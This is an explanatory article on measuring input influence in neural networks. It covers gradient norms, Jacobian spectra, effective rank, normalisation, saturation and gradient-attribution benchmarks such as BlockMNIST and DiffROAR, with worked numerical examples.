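# Gradient norms and Jacobian spectra as measures of input influence in neural networks

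## Gradients, Jacobians and singular values

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, using adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient norms and Jacobian spectra measure how strongly the network's output, or some state inside it, responds to a small change in the input. Both come from ordinary calculus, and researchers use them to find which parts of an input a trained network's result depends on.

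Suppose a language model has processed the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and we want to know which words affect its internal state at the last word. We could measure the size of the internal state, the size of a gradient, or the singular values of the full matrix of derivatives. These measurements can give different answers, and exact definitions make it easier to see why.

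### What a language model computes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is typically in the thousands. Each layer then computes an update for the vector at each token position, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers the network holds at a given layer for a given input form a latent vector, also called a hidden state, representation or activation. Finally, the model multiplies the last latent vector by a fixed unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token.

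Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, a paper on tracing a language model's predictions back to input tokens, write this compactly. With x₁, …, x_T for the embeddings of T tokens and y for the final latent vector at the last position,

y = f(x₁, …, x_T) and z = Wy,

where z holds the logits. Their y is the vector after the model's last normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before W acts on it. The same notation fits an image model if x is the list of pixel values. It also fits a stretch of a network: x can be the residual stream at layer 10 and y the residual stream at layer 20.

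### From the gradient to the Jacobian

The gradient of a single output number s, such as one logit, is the vector of partial derivatives of s with respect to every input coordinate. For s = 3x₁ + x₂², the gradient at the point (1, 2) is (3, 4), which has a norm (Euclidean length) of 5. A step of length 0.01 in the gradient's direction raises s by about 0.05, while a step of the same length at a right angle to it changes s by almost nothing. The norm of the gradient is thus the greatest change in s per unit of step length, for very small steps.

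A latent vector has d coordinates and therefore d gradients. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, define the Jacobian J as the matrix of all these partial derivatives, which one can build by stacking the gradients as rows. Row i shows how output i depends on all the inputs, and column j shows how all the outputs respond to input j. When the input moves from x to x + δ, the output moves to

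f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ + remainder,

and the remainder shrinks faster than δ does. First-order influence means the term Jδ alone. It holds at one input only: a different sentence has a different Jacobian, and swapping one word for another is not a small step.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian from layer 10 to layer 20 is the product of the Jacobians of the layers between. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so each factor in that product is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the update. Also by the chain rule, the Jacobian of the logits is W times the Jacobian of y.

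For text, it is convenient to keep one Jacobian per token, Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ, a d × d matrix. Answering the question about the keys and the cabinet then means comparing J₁, J₂, …, J_T. To rank the words, we need to reduce each matrix to a single number.

One way to get a number is to fix a direction v in the space of outputs and follow only the projection v·y = v₁y₁ + … + v_d y_d. This is a scalar, so it has a gradient. Differentiation is linear, and so, with the gradients written as rows,

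∇(v·y) = v₁∇y₁ + … + v_d∇y_d = vᵀJ.

The gradient of v·y is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, with the entries of v as the weights. Liu and colleagues define the influence of token t as the norm ‖vᵀJₜ‖. They prove that the largest first-order shift in v·y from a perturbation of xₜ of at most some small size ε is ε times this norm.

The choice of v determines which scalar v·y the gradient vᵀJ describes. If v is a single coordinate axis, the gradient is one row of J. If v is the row of W for the token "table", then v·y is the logit of "table". If v is y/‖y‖, held fixed at its current value, then vᵀJ is the gradient of the latent vector's norm. By the chain rule, the gradient of any differentiable scalar that depends on the input only through y, such as the probability of a word, is also a weighted sum of the rows of J, where the weights are the derivatives of that scalar with respect to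 y. A single gradient gives only one such sum, so even if vᵀJ is zero, a change of input may still move y a long way perpendicular to v.

### Singular values and what they summarise

Picture an input with two coordinates and a latent vector with two coordinates. All input changes of length 1 form a circle, and J maps the circle to an ellipse, possibly a tilted one. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of J, σ₁ ≥ σ₂. The long axis lies along the output direction b₁ in which y moves furthest, and one input direction a₁ on the circle lands at its tip. The input direction a₂, perpendicular to a₁, lands at the tip of the short axis. In symbols,

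Jaᵢ = σᵢbᵢ.

The aᵢ and bᵢ are the singular vectors. Every matrix, whatever its shape, has a singular value decomposition, and in more dimensions the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. The Jacobian spectrum is the full list of singular values in decreasing order. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, interpret a larger singular value as marking an input direction that causes a larger first-order change in the representation, and the distribution of the values as reflecting how many independent directions the model is sensitive to.

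The size of every gradient follows from the same decomposition:

‖vᵀJ‖² = σ₁²(v·b₁)² + σ₂²(v·b₂)² + …

Even for the same network and input, a v of length 1 gives a long gradient if it lies close to an output direction with a large singular value, and a short gradient if it lies close to one with a small singular value.

Two norms are commonly used to summarise the spectrum in a single number. The spectral norm is σ₁, the greatest first-order stretch of any input direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + …, a sum that equals the sum of the squared entries of J. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) show in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that, for a network with C outputs, the squared Frobenius norm is C times the mean of ‖vᵀJ‖² over random output directions v of length 1. It can therefore be estimated by taking gradients in random output directions, averaging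 their squared norms and multiplying by C.

Effective rank says over how many directions the singular values are spread. Chung and Kim compute it as

effective rank = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The value is 1 if only one singular value differs from zero, and k if k of them are equal and the rest are zero. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged, so effective rank carries no information about size. (The same name sometimes stands for the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, which usually gives somewhat different numbers.)

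Two small matrices are enough to show how these summaries differ. Here diag(p, q) is the 2 × 2 matrix with p and q on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| | diag(5, 0) | diag(3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 5, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 5 | 5 |
| Spectral norm | 5 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 25/25 = 1 | 49/25 = 1.96 |
| Norm of the gradient of y₁ | 5 | 3 |
| Norm of the gradient of y₂ | 0 | 4 |

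The matrices diag(3, 4) and diag(5, 0) have the same Frobenius norm because 3² + 4² = 5². But diag(5, 0) flattens the unit circle to a line segment, so the second input coordinate has no first-order effect and y₂ never changes. Under diag(3, 4), every input change of unit length has an effect of size between 3 and 4. If these were the Jacobians of two words in a sentence, the words would have equal influence by the Frobenius norm, while the word with diag(5, 0) would have more influence by the spectral norm and none by the gradient of y₂. These measures disagree even though each is computed correctly from the same two matrices. The matrices diag(5, 0) and diag(0, 5) have the same singular values but depend on different inputs, so telling them apart requires the singular vectors as well.

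Another way to summarize a Jacobian's size is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) use the trace in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, noting that there is "no single definition" of a large Jacobian. The trace is a sound choice for their matrix, the derivative of a softmax, because that matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its trace equals the sum of its singular values. It would be a poor choice for Jacobians in general. For example, a matrix that rotates the plane by 90 degrees and stretches it fivefold has a trace of zero, even though both its singular values are 5.

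### Backward passes and Jacobian-vector products

Software seldom computes the full matrix J. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train most neural networks, starts from a scalar output and applies the chain rule backward through the layers. One run is called a backward pass. For a direction v, a backward pass from the scalar v·y gives its gradient, the vector-Jacobian product vᵀJ. In a language model, one pass covers all token positions, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas computing the full matrix Jₜ takes d passes.

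A Jacobian-vector product takes an input direction a and yields Ja, the first-order change in all the outputs when the input moves in that direction (*You Only Linearize Once*, 2022). If a is a unit vector along a coordinate axis, the result is one column of J. Chung and Kim use such products to estimate the leading singular values of the Jacobians of image models, which are too large to form in full. They probe with k random perpendicular directions and obtain k singular values, so the effective rank they compute cannot exceed k.

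### Quantities that are easy to confuse

The norm of a latent vector, ‖y‖, describes the state at one input and involves no derivative. A network that mapped every sentence to the same vector could have a large ‖y‖, but its Jacobian would be zero. The norm of a gradient, ‖vᵀJ‖, measures dependence on the input, but only for the one scalar that v selects. The Jacobian spectrum covers every output direction and needs no v, but it takes more computation and leaves open how to turn the singular values into a ranking.

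One can also compute effective rank without derivatives, by taking the latent vectors of many inputs and using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. This version describes how widely the vectors scatter over a dataset. Chung and Kim computed both the Jacobian and covariance versions for 26 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a latent vector, and scaled the covariance version so that its maximum is 1. MAE ViT-B/16 had the lowest covariance value, 0.00 after rounding, but the effective rank of its Jacobian was 27.9. DINOv2 ViT-S/14 had the highest covariance value, 0.29, and the effective rank of its Jacobian was 26.8. So the latent vectors of a dataset can vary along very few directions even though the network responds to many directions around each input.

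The derivatives here are with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. This is the less common case in machine learning. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, describes the field's practice as mainly differentiating one scalar objective with respect to many parameters (the weights). The word "Jacobian" can also refer to derivatives with respect to either inputs or weights. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026), for example, uses J for a matrix of derivatives with respect to weights.

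Hoffman and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and measured the average Frobenius norm of its input Jacobian on test images. The norm was 32.9 without either of the penalties they compared, 4.6 with a standard penalty on the size of the weights, and 1.1 with a penalty on the input Jacobian. The two penalties would be equivalent for a linear model, but they had different effects on this network. Test accuracy was between 98.9 and 99.2 per cent in all three cases, so networks that classify about equally well can differ thirtyfold in how strongly their outputs respond to the input.

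## What the mathematics says about norms and spectra

Small functions whose derivatives we can compute by hand show where the length of a latent vector, the norm of a gradient and the Jacobian spectrum each mislead. They also show which questions we can answer exactly with a single norm. In a few of the examples, every measure based on first derivatives fails, including the full spectrum.

### Large vectors that hardly depend on the input

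The length of a latent vector y sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its sensitivity to the input x. A constant y of length 100 has a Jacobian J of zero, while y = 1000(x − x₀) has length zero at x = x₀, where all the singular values of J are 1,000. Adding a constant vector to y can give it any length without changing J.

Language models come close to the constant case. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few coordinates with values up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations sit in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values stay largely the same whatever the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single layer, where the affected token's vector grows to hundreds of times the size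 of its neighbours. The paper studies Qwen3-4B, which adds no special start token, so different texts begin with different embeddings. After that layer, the first token's vector still pointed in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks.

Sun and colleagues also changed these values in an experiment recounted in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Setting them to zero badly damaged the model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs did little harm. Later layers thus depend on the large values, even though the values carry little information about the text. Ranking positions by ‖y‖ would put the first token highest. Yet a language model computes each position only from that position and earlier ones, so the Jacobian of the first token's vector with respect to every later token is zero, however large the vector's norm is.

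J can be large in absolute terms even when a vector's direction is nearly constant. If a vector of length 10,000 moves sideways by 100, its direction changes by about half a degree, but 100 could be more than the length of an ordinary token's vector.

### Normalisation makes long vectors harder to turn

Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. The simplest version divides a vector x by its length. Differentiating xᵢ/‖x‖ with respect to xⱼ gives −xᵢxⱼ/‖x‖³, plus 1/‖x‖ if i = j. With x̂ for x/‖x‖, the whole Jacobian is

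(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)/‖x‖.

The Jacobian of x/‖x‖ is (I − x̂x̂ᵀ)/‖x‖. The matrix I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes the part of a perturbation that lies along x and keeps the perpendicular part, so the Jacobian has one singular value of zero and d − 1 equal to 1/‖x‖. The singular values are 0.2 and 0 at x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and 0.02 and 0 at (30, 40). A perpendicular step of length 0.1 turns the shorter vector by about 1.1 degrees and the longer one by about 0.11 degrees, a tenth as much.

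RMSNorm, a common choice in language models, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is ‖x‖/√d. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives its Jacobian as the matrix above multiplied by √d. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) points out that the projection has a spectral norm of 1. The greatest stretch is therefore √d/‖x‖. For d = 4,096, this is 1 for a vector of length 64 and 0.01 for a vector of length 6,400. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *KiteNorm* (2026) derives the Jacobian of that step, which removes the direction in which all coordinates increase by the same amount. LayerNorm's Jacobian therefore has two singular values of zero.

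In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a small constant under the square root. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian with both and shows that a token with massive activations, and therefore a very long vector, passes a smaller gradient back to earlier layers. The paper proposes that one function of massive activations is to damp the unusually large gradients that some tokens receive in training. The start-of-text token in OLMo-2 has the opposite problem, because its root mean square is unusually small at certain layers. Dividing by it would inflate the token's gradient, so *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) caps the factor 1/rms.

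This assumes that the perturbation has a given absolute size. If an earlier layer makes both x and the perturbation ten times larger, the Jacobian up to that point grows tenfold. The next normalisation then divides by a length that has also grown tenfold, so the two factors cancel. For this reason, *Chaos in reason* describes normalisation as a counterweight to stretching. To compare the influence of two tokens on a later layer, one should include the normalisation in the Jacobian, because the Jacobian just before it can be large even when the token has no effect downstream.

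The way a network is coded can also change the Jacobian that backpropagation returns. *Transforming Rank* (2026) separates the two factors of the RMSNorm Jacobian, the rescaling and the projection, by dividing x by its root mean square and treating that number as a constant during backpropagation. The outputs are identical to those of RMSNorm, but the returned Jacobian lacks the projection. This is useful as an experiment on training, but it would be wrong as a measure of input influence, because the matrix is no longer the derivative of the function that the network computes.

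### One gradient covers one output direction

If y is the output of an RMSNorm with a gain of 1 in every coordinate, then ‖y‖ is √d for every input, ignoring the small constant. The gradient of ‖y‖ is therefore zero for every token, even though y can turn in d − 1 directions. Liu and colleagues use this gradient (v = y/‖y‖) as one of their influence measures. It gives a useful signal in LLaMA models only because the learned gain differs between coordinates, which lets ‖y‖ vary.

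The gradient vᵀJ is zero exactly when v is perpendicular to every output direction bᵢ with a non-zero singular value σᵢ, however large those singular values are. This follows from the formula for ‖vᵀJ‖² in the previous section, which is Pythagoras's theorem applied to vᵀJ as a sum of the perpendicular vectors σᵢ(v·bᵢ)aᵢᵀ. The squared lengths of these vectors can't be negative, so they add up to zero only if each one is zero.

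A gradient need not vanish to change a ranking. Take two words with the Jacobians diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4) from the previous section, and let v be a vector of length 1 at some angle to the y₁ axis:

| Angle of v | ‖vᵀJ‖ for diag(5, 0) | ‖vᵀJ‖ for diag(3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 30° | 4.33 | 3.28 |
| 45° | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 60° | 2.50 | 3.77 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The word with Jacobian diag(5, 0) has more influence than the other word when the output direction v is below 45 degrees, and less when v is above. Both Jacobians stay fixed as v changes. Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on v when a language model continued a series of numbers. The gradient of the correct number's logit highlighted different inputs from the gradient of ‖y‖.

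### Confidence shrinks the loss gradient

The gradient of the loss is a convenient measure of influence because training software already computes it, but its size also depends on how well the model predicts the correct token. For a language model, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation* describes how the gradient of this loss travels back through the model. It starts as the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. It is then multiplied by the unembedding matrix and passes through the final normalisation. As p approaches 1, the starting vector approaches zero, which scales down the gradient at every later step.

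Consider a model with two tokens in its vocabulary and y = x, z = y. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix at every input, with both singular values equal to 1. Let the correct token's logit lead the other by some margin:

| Lead of the correct token | p | Norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000064 |

The loss gradient falls by a factor of about 11,000 from the first row to the last, while the representation responds to its input exactly as before. If we change only the label, making the other token the correct one, the loss gradient in the last row rises to 1.41, although the input, the latent vector and the Jacobian stay the same.

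Leaving out the label and differentiating the probabilities does not solve this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, show that the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the final latent vector is (diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p now stands for the whole vector of probabilities. Its squared Frobenius norm is

p₁²‖w₁ − μ‖² + p₂²‖w₂ − μ‖² + …,

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i and μ is the average of the rows, weighted by probability. If one token takes all the probability, μ equals its row and every term vanishes. The Jacobian of the logits with respect to the same latent vector is W throughout. (Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so the logits also register shifts that do not affect the prediction.)

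*Beyond Confidence* measures stability as the reciprocal of the probability Jacobian's norm. On one mathematics word problem, Llama-3.1-8B had 100 per cent accuracy and a stability of 8.20 with a prompt that contained worked examples. With a different instruction and no examples, it had zero accuracy and a stability of 49,450, so the norm was about 6,000 times smaller than with the first prompt.

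A small norm does not necessarily mean a confident prediction either. If the probability is spread evenly over n tokens, each pᵢ² is 1/n², so the sum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Across 309 varied prompts, the stability measure correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability. Across 360 prompts selected for confident predictions, that correlation was 0.08, while stability correlated at 0.62 with the gap between the top two logits.

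Whether this shrinkage is a defect depends on what one wants to measure. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of image classifiers and found that the norm of the probability Jacobian predicted test performance better than that of the logit Jacobian. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. The probability Jacobian can therefore be informative about a classifier's decisions, but a low norm for one input does not show that the representation ignores that input.

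### Questions that a norm answers exactly

We may want to know how far a small change to one token could move one chosen score. For this, the norm of a single gradient is the right measure. Let v select the score v·y, and let δ be a change to the token's embedding with length at most ε. To first order, the score moves by vᵀJδ, the dot product of the gradient and δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

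vᵀJδ ≤ ‖vᵀJ‖ ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖vᵀJ‖.

If δ has length ε and points along the gradient, both inequalities become equalities. This proves Liu and colleagues' result that the largest first-order change is ε‖vᵀJ‖. For diag(3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the gradient is (1.8, 3.2), with length 3.67, so a step of length 0.01 can raise the score by at most 0.0367. This calculation doesn't require the Jacobian's singular directions.

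When we use gradient norms to rank words, the vector v must be the same for all the words we compare, or at least have the same length. The rows of W differ in length, so a larger gradient norm for the logit of "table" than for that of "chair" may only reflect a longer row. The gradient norm is also the maximum rate of change over all directions in embedding space, most of which lead to no real word. The first-order estimate of the effect of replacing "keys" with "key" is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the two embeddings. This dot product can be close to zero even when the gradient norm is large.

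The Frobenius norm answers a question about random changes. Let the coordinates of δ be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance s². Output i changes by Jᵢ₁δ₁ + Jᵢ₂δ₂ + … When we square this and take the average, the products of different coordinates average to zero and each δⱼ² averages to s². Adding up the outputs gives

mean of ‖Jδ‖² = s²‖J‖_F²,

where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Novak and colleagues used this derivation to interpret their measure as sensitivity in the average case. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies the same identity to world models, which predict how an encoded scene will develop. Averaging the squared lengths of Jacobian-vector products in random directions gives the estimate without forming J. In every task, it was lower for the version of the model trained on noisy images. A comparison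 of outputs before and after an actual small change agreed, which suggests that the first-order approximation was good enough for that comparison.

Matrices with the same root-mean-square response can still differ in how often the response is small. With s = 0.01, diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4) both give a root-mean-square response of 0.05, but the response is below 0.01 about 16 per cent of the time for diag(5, 0) and about 4 per cent of the time for diag(3, 4). This happens because random noise sometimes falls almost entirely in the direction that diag(5, 0) maps to zero.

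### What the singular values and vectors add

The spectral norm, σ₁, is the largest value of ‖vᵀJ‖ over all output directions v of length 1, and this worst case occurs at v = b₁. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, treats the same worst case for a whole network, where the Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. For a differentiable network, that constant is the highest spectral norm at any input. The spectral norm at one sentence is only a lower bound on the constant, so a low value there does not guarantee low values at other sentences.

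The worst-case response can be much larger than the average. For a random step of fixed length ε in d dimensions, the root-mean-square response is ε‖J‖_F/√d. If d is 4,096 and J has a single non-zero singular value of 5, the worst step moves y by 5ε, but a random step typically moves it by about 0.08ε, 64 times less. Testing such a network with random noise would make it look almost insensitive.

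The full list of singular values can distinguish Jacobians that have the same Frobenius norm. Suppose two 100 × 100 Jacobians both have a Frobenius norm of 10. The first has one singular value of 10 and 99 of zero, and the second has 100 singular values of 1. They respond equally to random noise on average, but the first has an effective rank of 1 and a worst-case stretch of 10, while the second has an effective rank of 100 and stretches every direction by 1. The first-order effect of an input change depends only on its component along a₁, the input direction with singular value 10, in the first Jacobian, but on all 100 components in the second.

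We can rebuild J from its singular values and singular vectors together, and then compute the gradient of every score v·y. The singular vectors also show which input directions have a singular value of zero, such as x for RMSNorm, and whether a word pushes y in a direction that affects the prediction we care about.

### Results that depend on the choice of scale

Singular values measure output change per unit of input change, so they depend on the choice of units, and latent vectors have no natural units. Suppose a model computes its logits as Wy, where y is the final latent vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing y with Ay and W with WA⁻¹ gives the same logits for every input, because WA⁻¹Ay = Wy. But the Jacobian of the final latent vector changes from J to AJ, which can have different singular values.

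The words with diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4) had the same Frobenius norm, 5. If A = diag(10, 1), their norms become 50 and 30.3. If A = diag(1, 10), they become 5 and 40.1. So we can rank either word first by choosing A, without changing any prediction. Effective rank also depends on A. If J is invertible at some input, choosing A = J⁻¹ turns the Jacobian there into the identity, with every singular value equal to 1. Only the number of non-zero singular values is the same for every choice of A.

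The gradient of a particular logit does not have this problem. If w is the token's row of W, the new gradient is wᵀA⁻¹AJ = wᵀJ, the same as before. The single gradient has this advantage over the spectrum because it uses an output that the model's behaviour defines.

A trained model comes with one particular set of coordinates, so its spectrum is well defined. Difficulties arise when comparing layers or models, and in small decisions about where to measure. For example, one can take the latent vector just before or just after RMSNorm multiplies it by the learned gain. The next weight matrix could absorb that gain without changing the outputs, yet the two Jacobians have different spectra.

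Rescaling the input can also change the Jacobian norm without changing the model's outputs. If one model has embeddings 50 times as long as another's, and first-layer weights 50 times smaller to compensate, its outputs are the same but its input Jacobian is 50 times smaller. Multiplying the norm by ‖x‖/‖y‖ turns it into a ratio of relative changes and removes this difference. But a constant component may account for most of ‖y‖, as with massive activations, and then the ratio is small even if y responds strongly to x. Measuring output changes by their effect on the token probabilities, as the Fisher metric does, removes the dependence on the coordinates of y but not on those of x.

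### Where first derivatives fail altogether

At the point (1, 1), the inputs to the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) sum to 2, so the output is capped at 1 and a small change to either input has no effect. Both derivatives are zero, so the Jacobian is a row of zeros and its only singular value is zero. But setting both inputs to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to explain saturation, where an output stops changing once its inputs are large enough. The example also shows a problem with removing inputs one at a time, a common alternative to gradients. Removing either input from (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so each input gets an importance of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a version with one input, 1 − max(0,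 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero on the flat part, so plain gradients fail the paper's requirement that if two inputs differ in a single feature and lead to different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

Saturation also occurs in trained networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually raised the pixels of images given to the classifier Inception from zero to their actual brightness. For most images, the prediction flattened out by a fifth of that brightness. The paper hypothesizes that high accuracy does not prevent saturation, because gradients flatten after the network has learned the important features well. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found an extreme case in a hand-built network that processes strings of letters. At the network's most saturated setting, multiplying the gradient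 by the input gave every letter a score of zero.

One remedy is integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution*, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), both derivatives are 1 in the first half of the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 in the second half. Each input therefore scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change of 1. If the baseline is (1, 0), however, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 along the whole path, and x₂ scores 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that saturation is a risk for any purely local method, and that path methods reduce the problem but give results that depend on the baseline and the path.

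Derivatives can also overstate an input's influence. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. The Jacobian at a single point could therefore indicate elevenfold amplification or a large effect with the wrong sign. Averaging the Jacobian over many inputs smooths out these oscillations, but it can also cancel real effects of opposite sign.

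Products cause a different problem, because smaller positive factors have larger derivatives. Let g = w₁w₂w₃ with positive weights, a simple model of one path through a network where each layer multiplies the signal by a weight. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is g/wᵢ. For the weights 0.1, 2 and 5, the product is 1 and the derivatives are 10, 0.5 and 0.2. Someone who thinks a larger weight contributes more to the path would therefore get the wrong order by ranking the weights by their derivatives.

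Whether larger factors deserve more credit is debatable. Raising any one of the three by 1 per cent raises the product by 1 per cent, and setting any one to zero makes the product zero, so by these tests they are equally important. The derivatives correctly measure something narrower, namely how much the product changes when the same small amount is added to any one factor. The derivatives of log g with respect to the logarithms of the three weights are all 1, so the fiftyfold difference between the derivatives for the smallest and largest factors came entirely from measuring changes in absolute rather than relative terms.

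The spectrum adds no information beyond the gradient here, because g has a single output. Its Jacobian has one row, so its only singular value is the length of the gradient, about 10.01. The corresponding input direction is the gradient scaled to length 1, roughly (0.999, 0.050, 0.020), which gives the same ranking of the factors as the gradient itself.

The same arithmetic applies to activations. Many language models contain gated layers, which multiply a number called the gate by another called the value. If the gate is 0.01 and the value is 100, their product is 1, and its derivative is 100 with respect to the gate and 0.01 with respect to the value. Inputs that act on the gate would then rank far above inputs that act equally strongly on the value, even though setting either number to zero would make the product zero.

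## Tests of input gradients where the right answer is known

Nobody can tell which inputs matter to a trained network just by inspecting it, so several groups built tasks where they chose which inputs would matter. They put all the information about the label in one part of the input and checked whether the gradient was large there. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use classifiers of images or DNA. Researchers have since focused more on why gradients differ between networks trained in the same way, and why they look noisy.

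### A digit in one half of the image

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested whether pixels with a larger gradient magnitude matter more to the prediction, as many explanations of image classifiers assume. They used the gradient of the predicted class's logit, which is one row of the logit Jacobian.

Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two 28 × 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block holds a square with diagonals that carries no information about the label. The block on top is chosen at random. The trained networks reached 99.99 per cent test accuracy, and blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so a correct importance map should highlight the signal block.

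After standard training, a fully connected network and ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, had large gradients in both blocks. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small worst-case alterations, the gradients were large only on the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also highlights the places where other images hold their digit. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top, and the gradients of standard networks no longer highlighted the null block. Networks trained on that version scored 100 per cent on images with the digit on top and about 55 per cent, barely better than guessing, on images with the digit at the bottom.

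They also prove that leakage occurs in a simpler setting. In its smallest form, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are zero, and the label is the sign of the non-zero number. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can classify these inputs with the largest possible margin and still have a loss gradient with the same magnitude at all five positions that can carry the label, and zero at the other five. This gradient separates positions that sometimes matter from positions that never do, but it doesn't show which one matters in a given input.

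The linear function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ has all five derivatives equal to 1 at the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …). These derivatives are correct, because raising x₃ would raise f, but x₃ is zero here and contributes nothing to the current value of f. Shah and colleagues concede that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people read gradient maps as showing which parts of the image led to the prediction. In this test, the gradient correctly measures first-order influence but does not explain the decision.

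Singular values would not have helped in either case. The network in the proof has one output, so the only singular value at each position is the gradient's magnitude, and the five-way tie remains. BlockMNIST has two logits, but a digit-like change in the null block can still move them, so the singular values for that block should not be small either. Five other attribution methods also marked the null block, including one that covers patches of the image and records how the output changes, so the problem is not limited to derivatives.

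An example suggests why adversarial training helps. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, lowering the first five numbers of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …) takes the linear f from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign. A second function counts each number only by the amount its size exceeds 0.5. Under the same attack, its value is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, which has the right sign. This function is flat around zero, so its gradient at the original input is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a wide network against attacks of this size.

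### Retraining on the highest-ranked pixels

For ordinary photographs, the right answer is unknown. Shah and colleagues therefore devised DiffROAR, a test that asks how much a new network can learn from the pixels that the gradient ranks highest. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by gradient magnitude.
2. Keep the top k per cent of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero, train a new network on the result and measure its test accuracy.
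3. Do the same with the bottom k per cent.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative value means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Retraining is necessary because a network trained only on whole photographs may fail on masked ones for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

For standard networks, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN (house numbers), about zero on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and negative on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (colour photographs) whenever k was below about 40. The main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 experiments used ResNets, but Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with three other convolutional networks. At k = 20, the differences were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after standard training, and roughly 15 points after adversarial training. The gap was widest on SVHN, at about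 40 points for one adversarially trained network with k = 5.

DiffROAR assumes that the retrained networks use the same features as the original. If a retrained network learns from pixels that the original ignored, the score reflects the data more than the original network. The score is also uninformative when every pixel carries the same information, because every ranking then scores zero. BlockMNIST has neither weakness, so the agreement between the two tests is more persuasive than either result alone.

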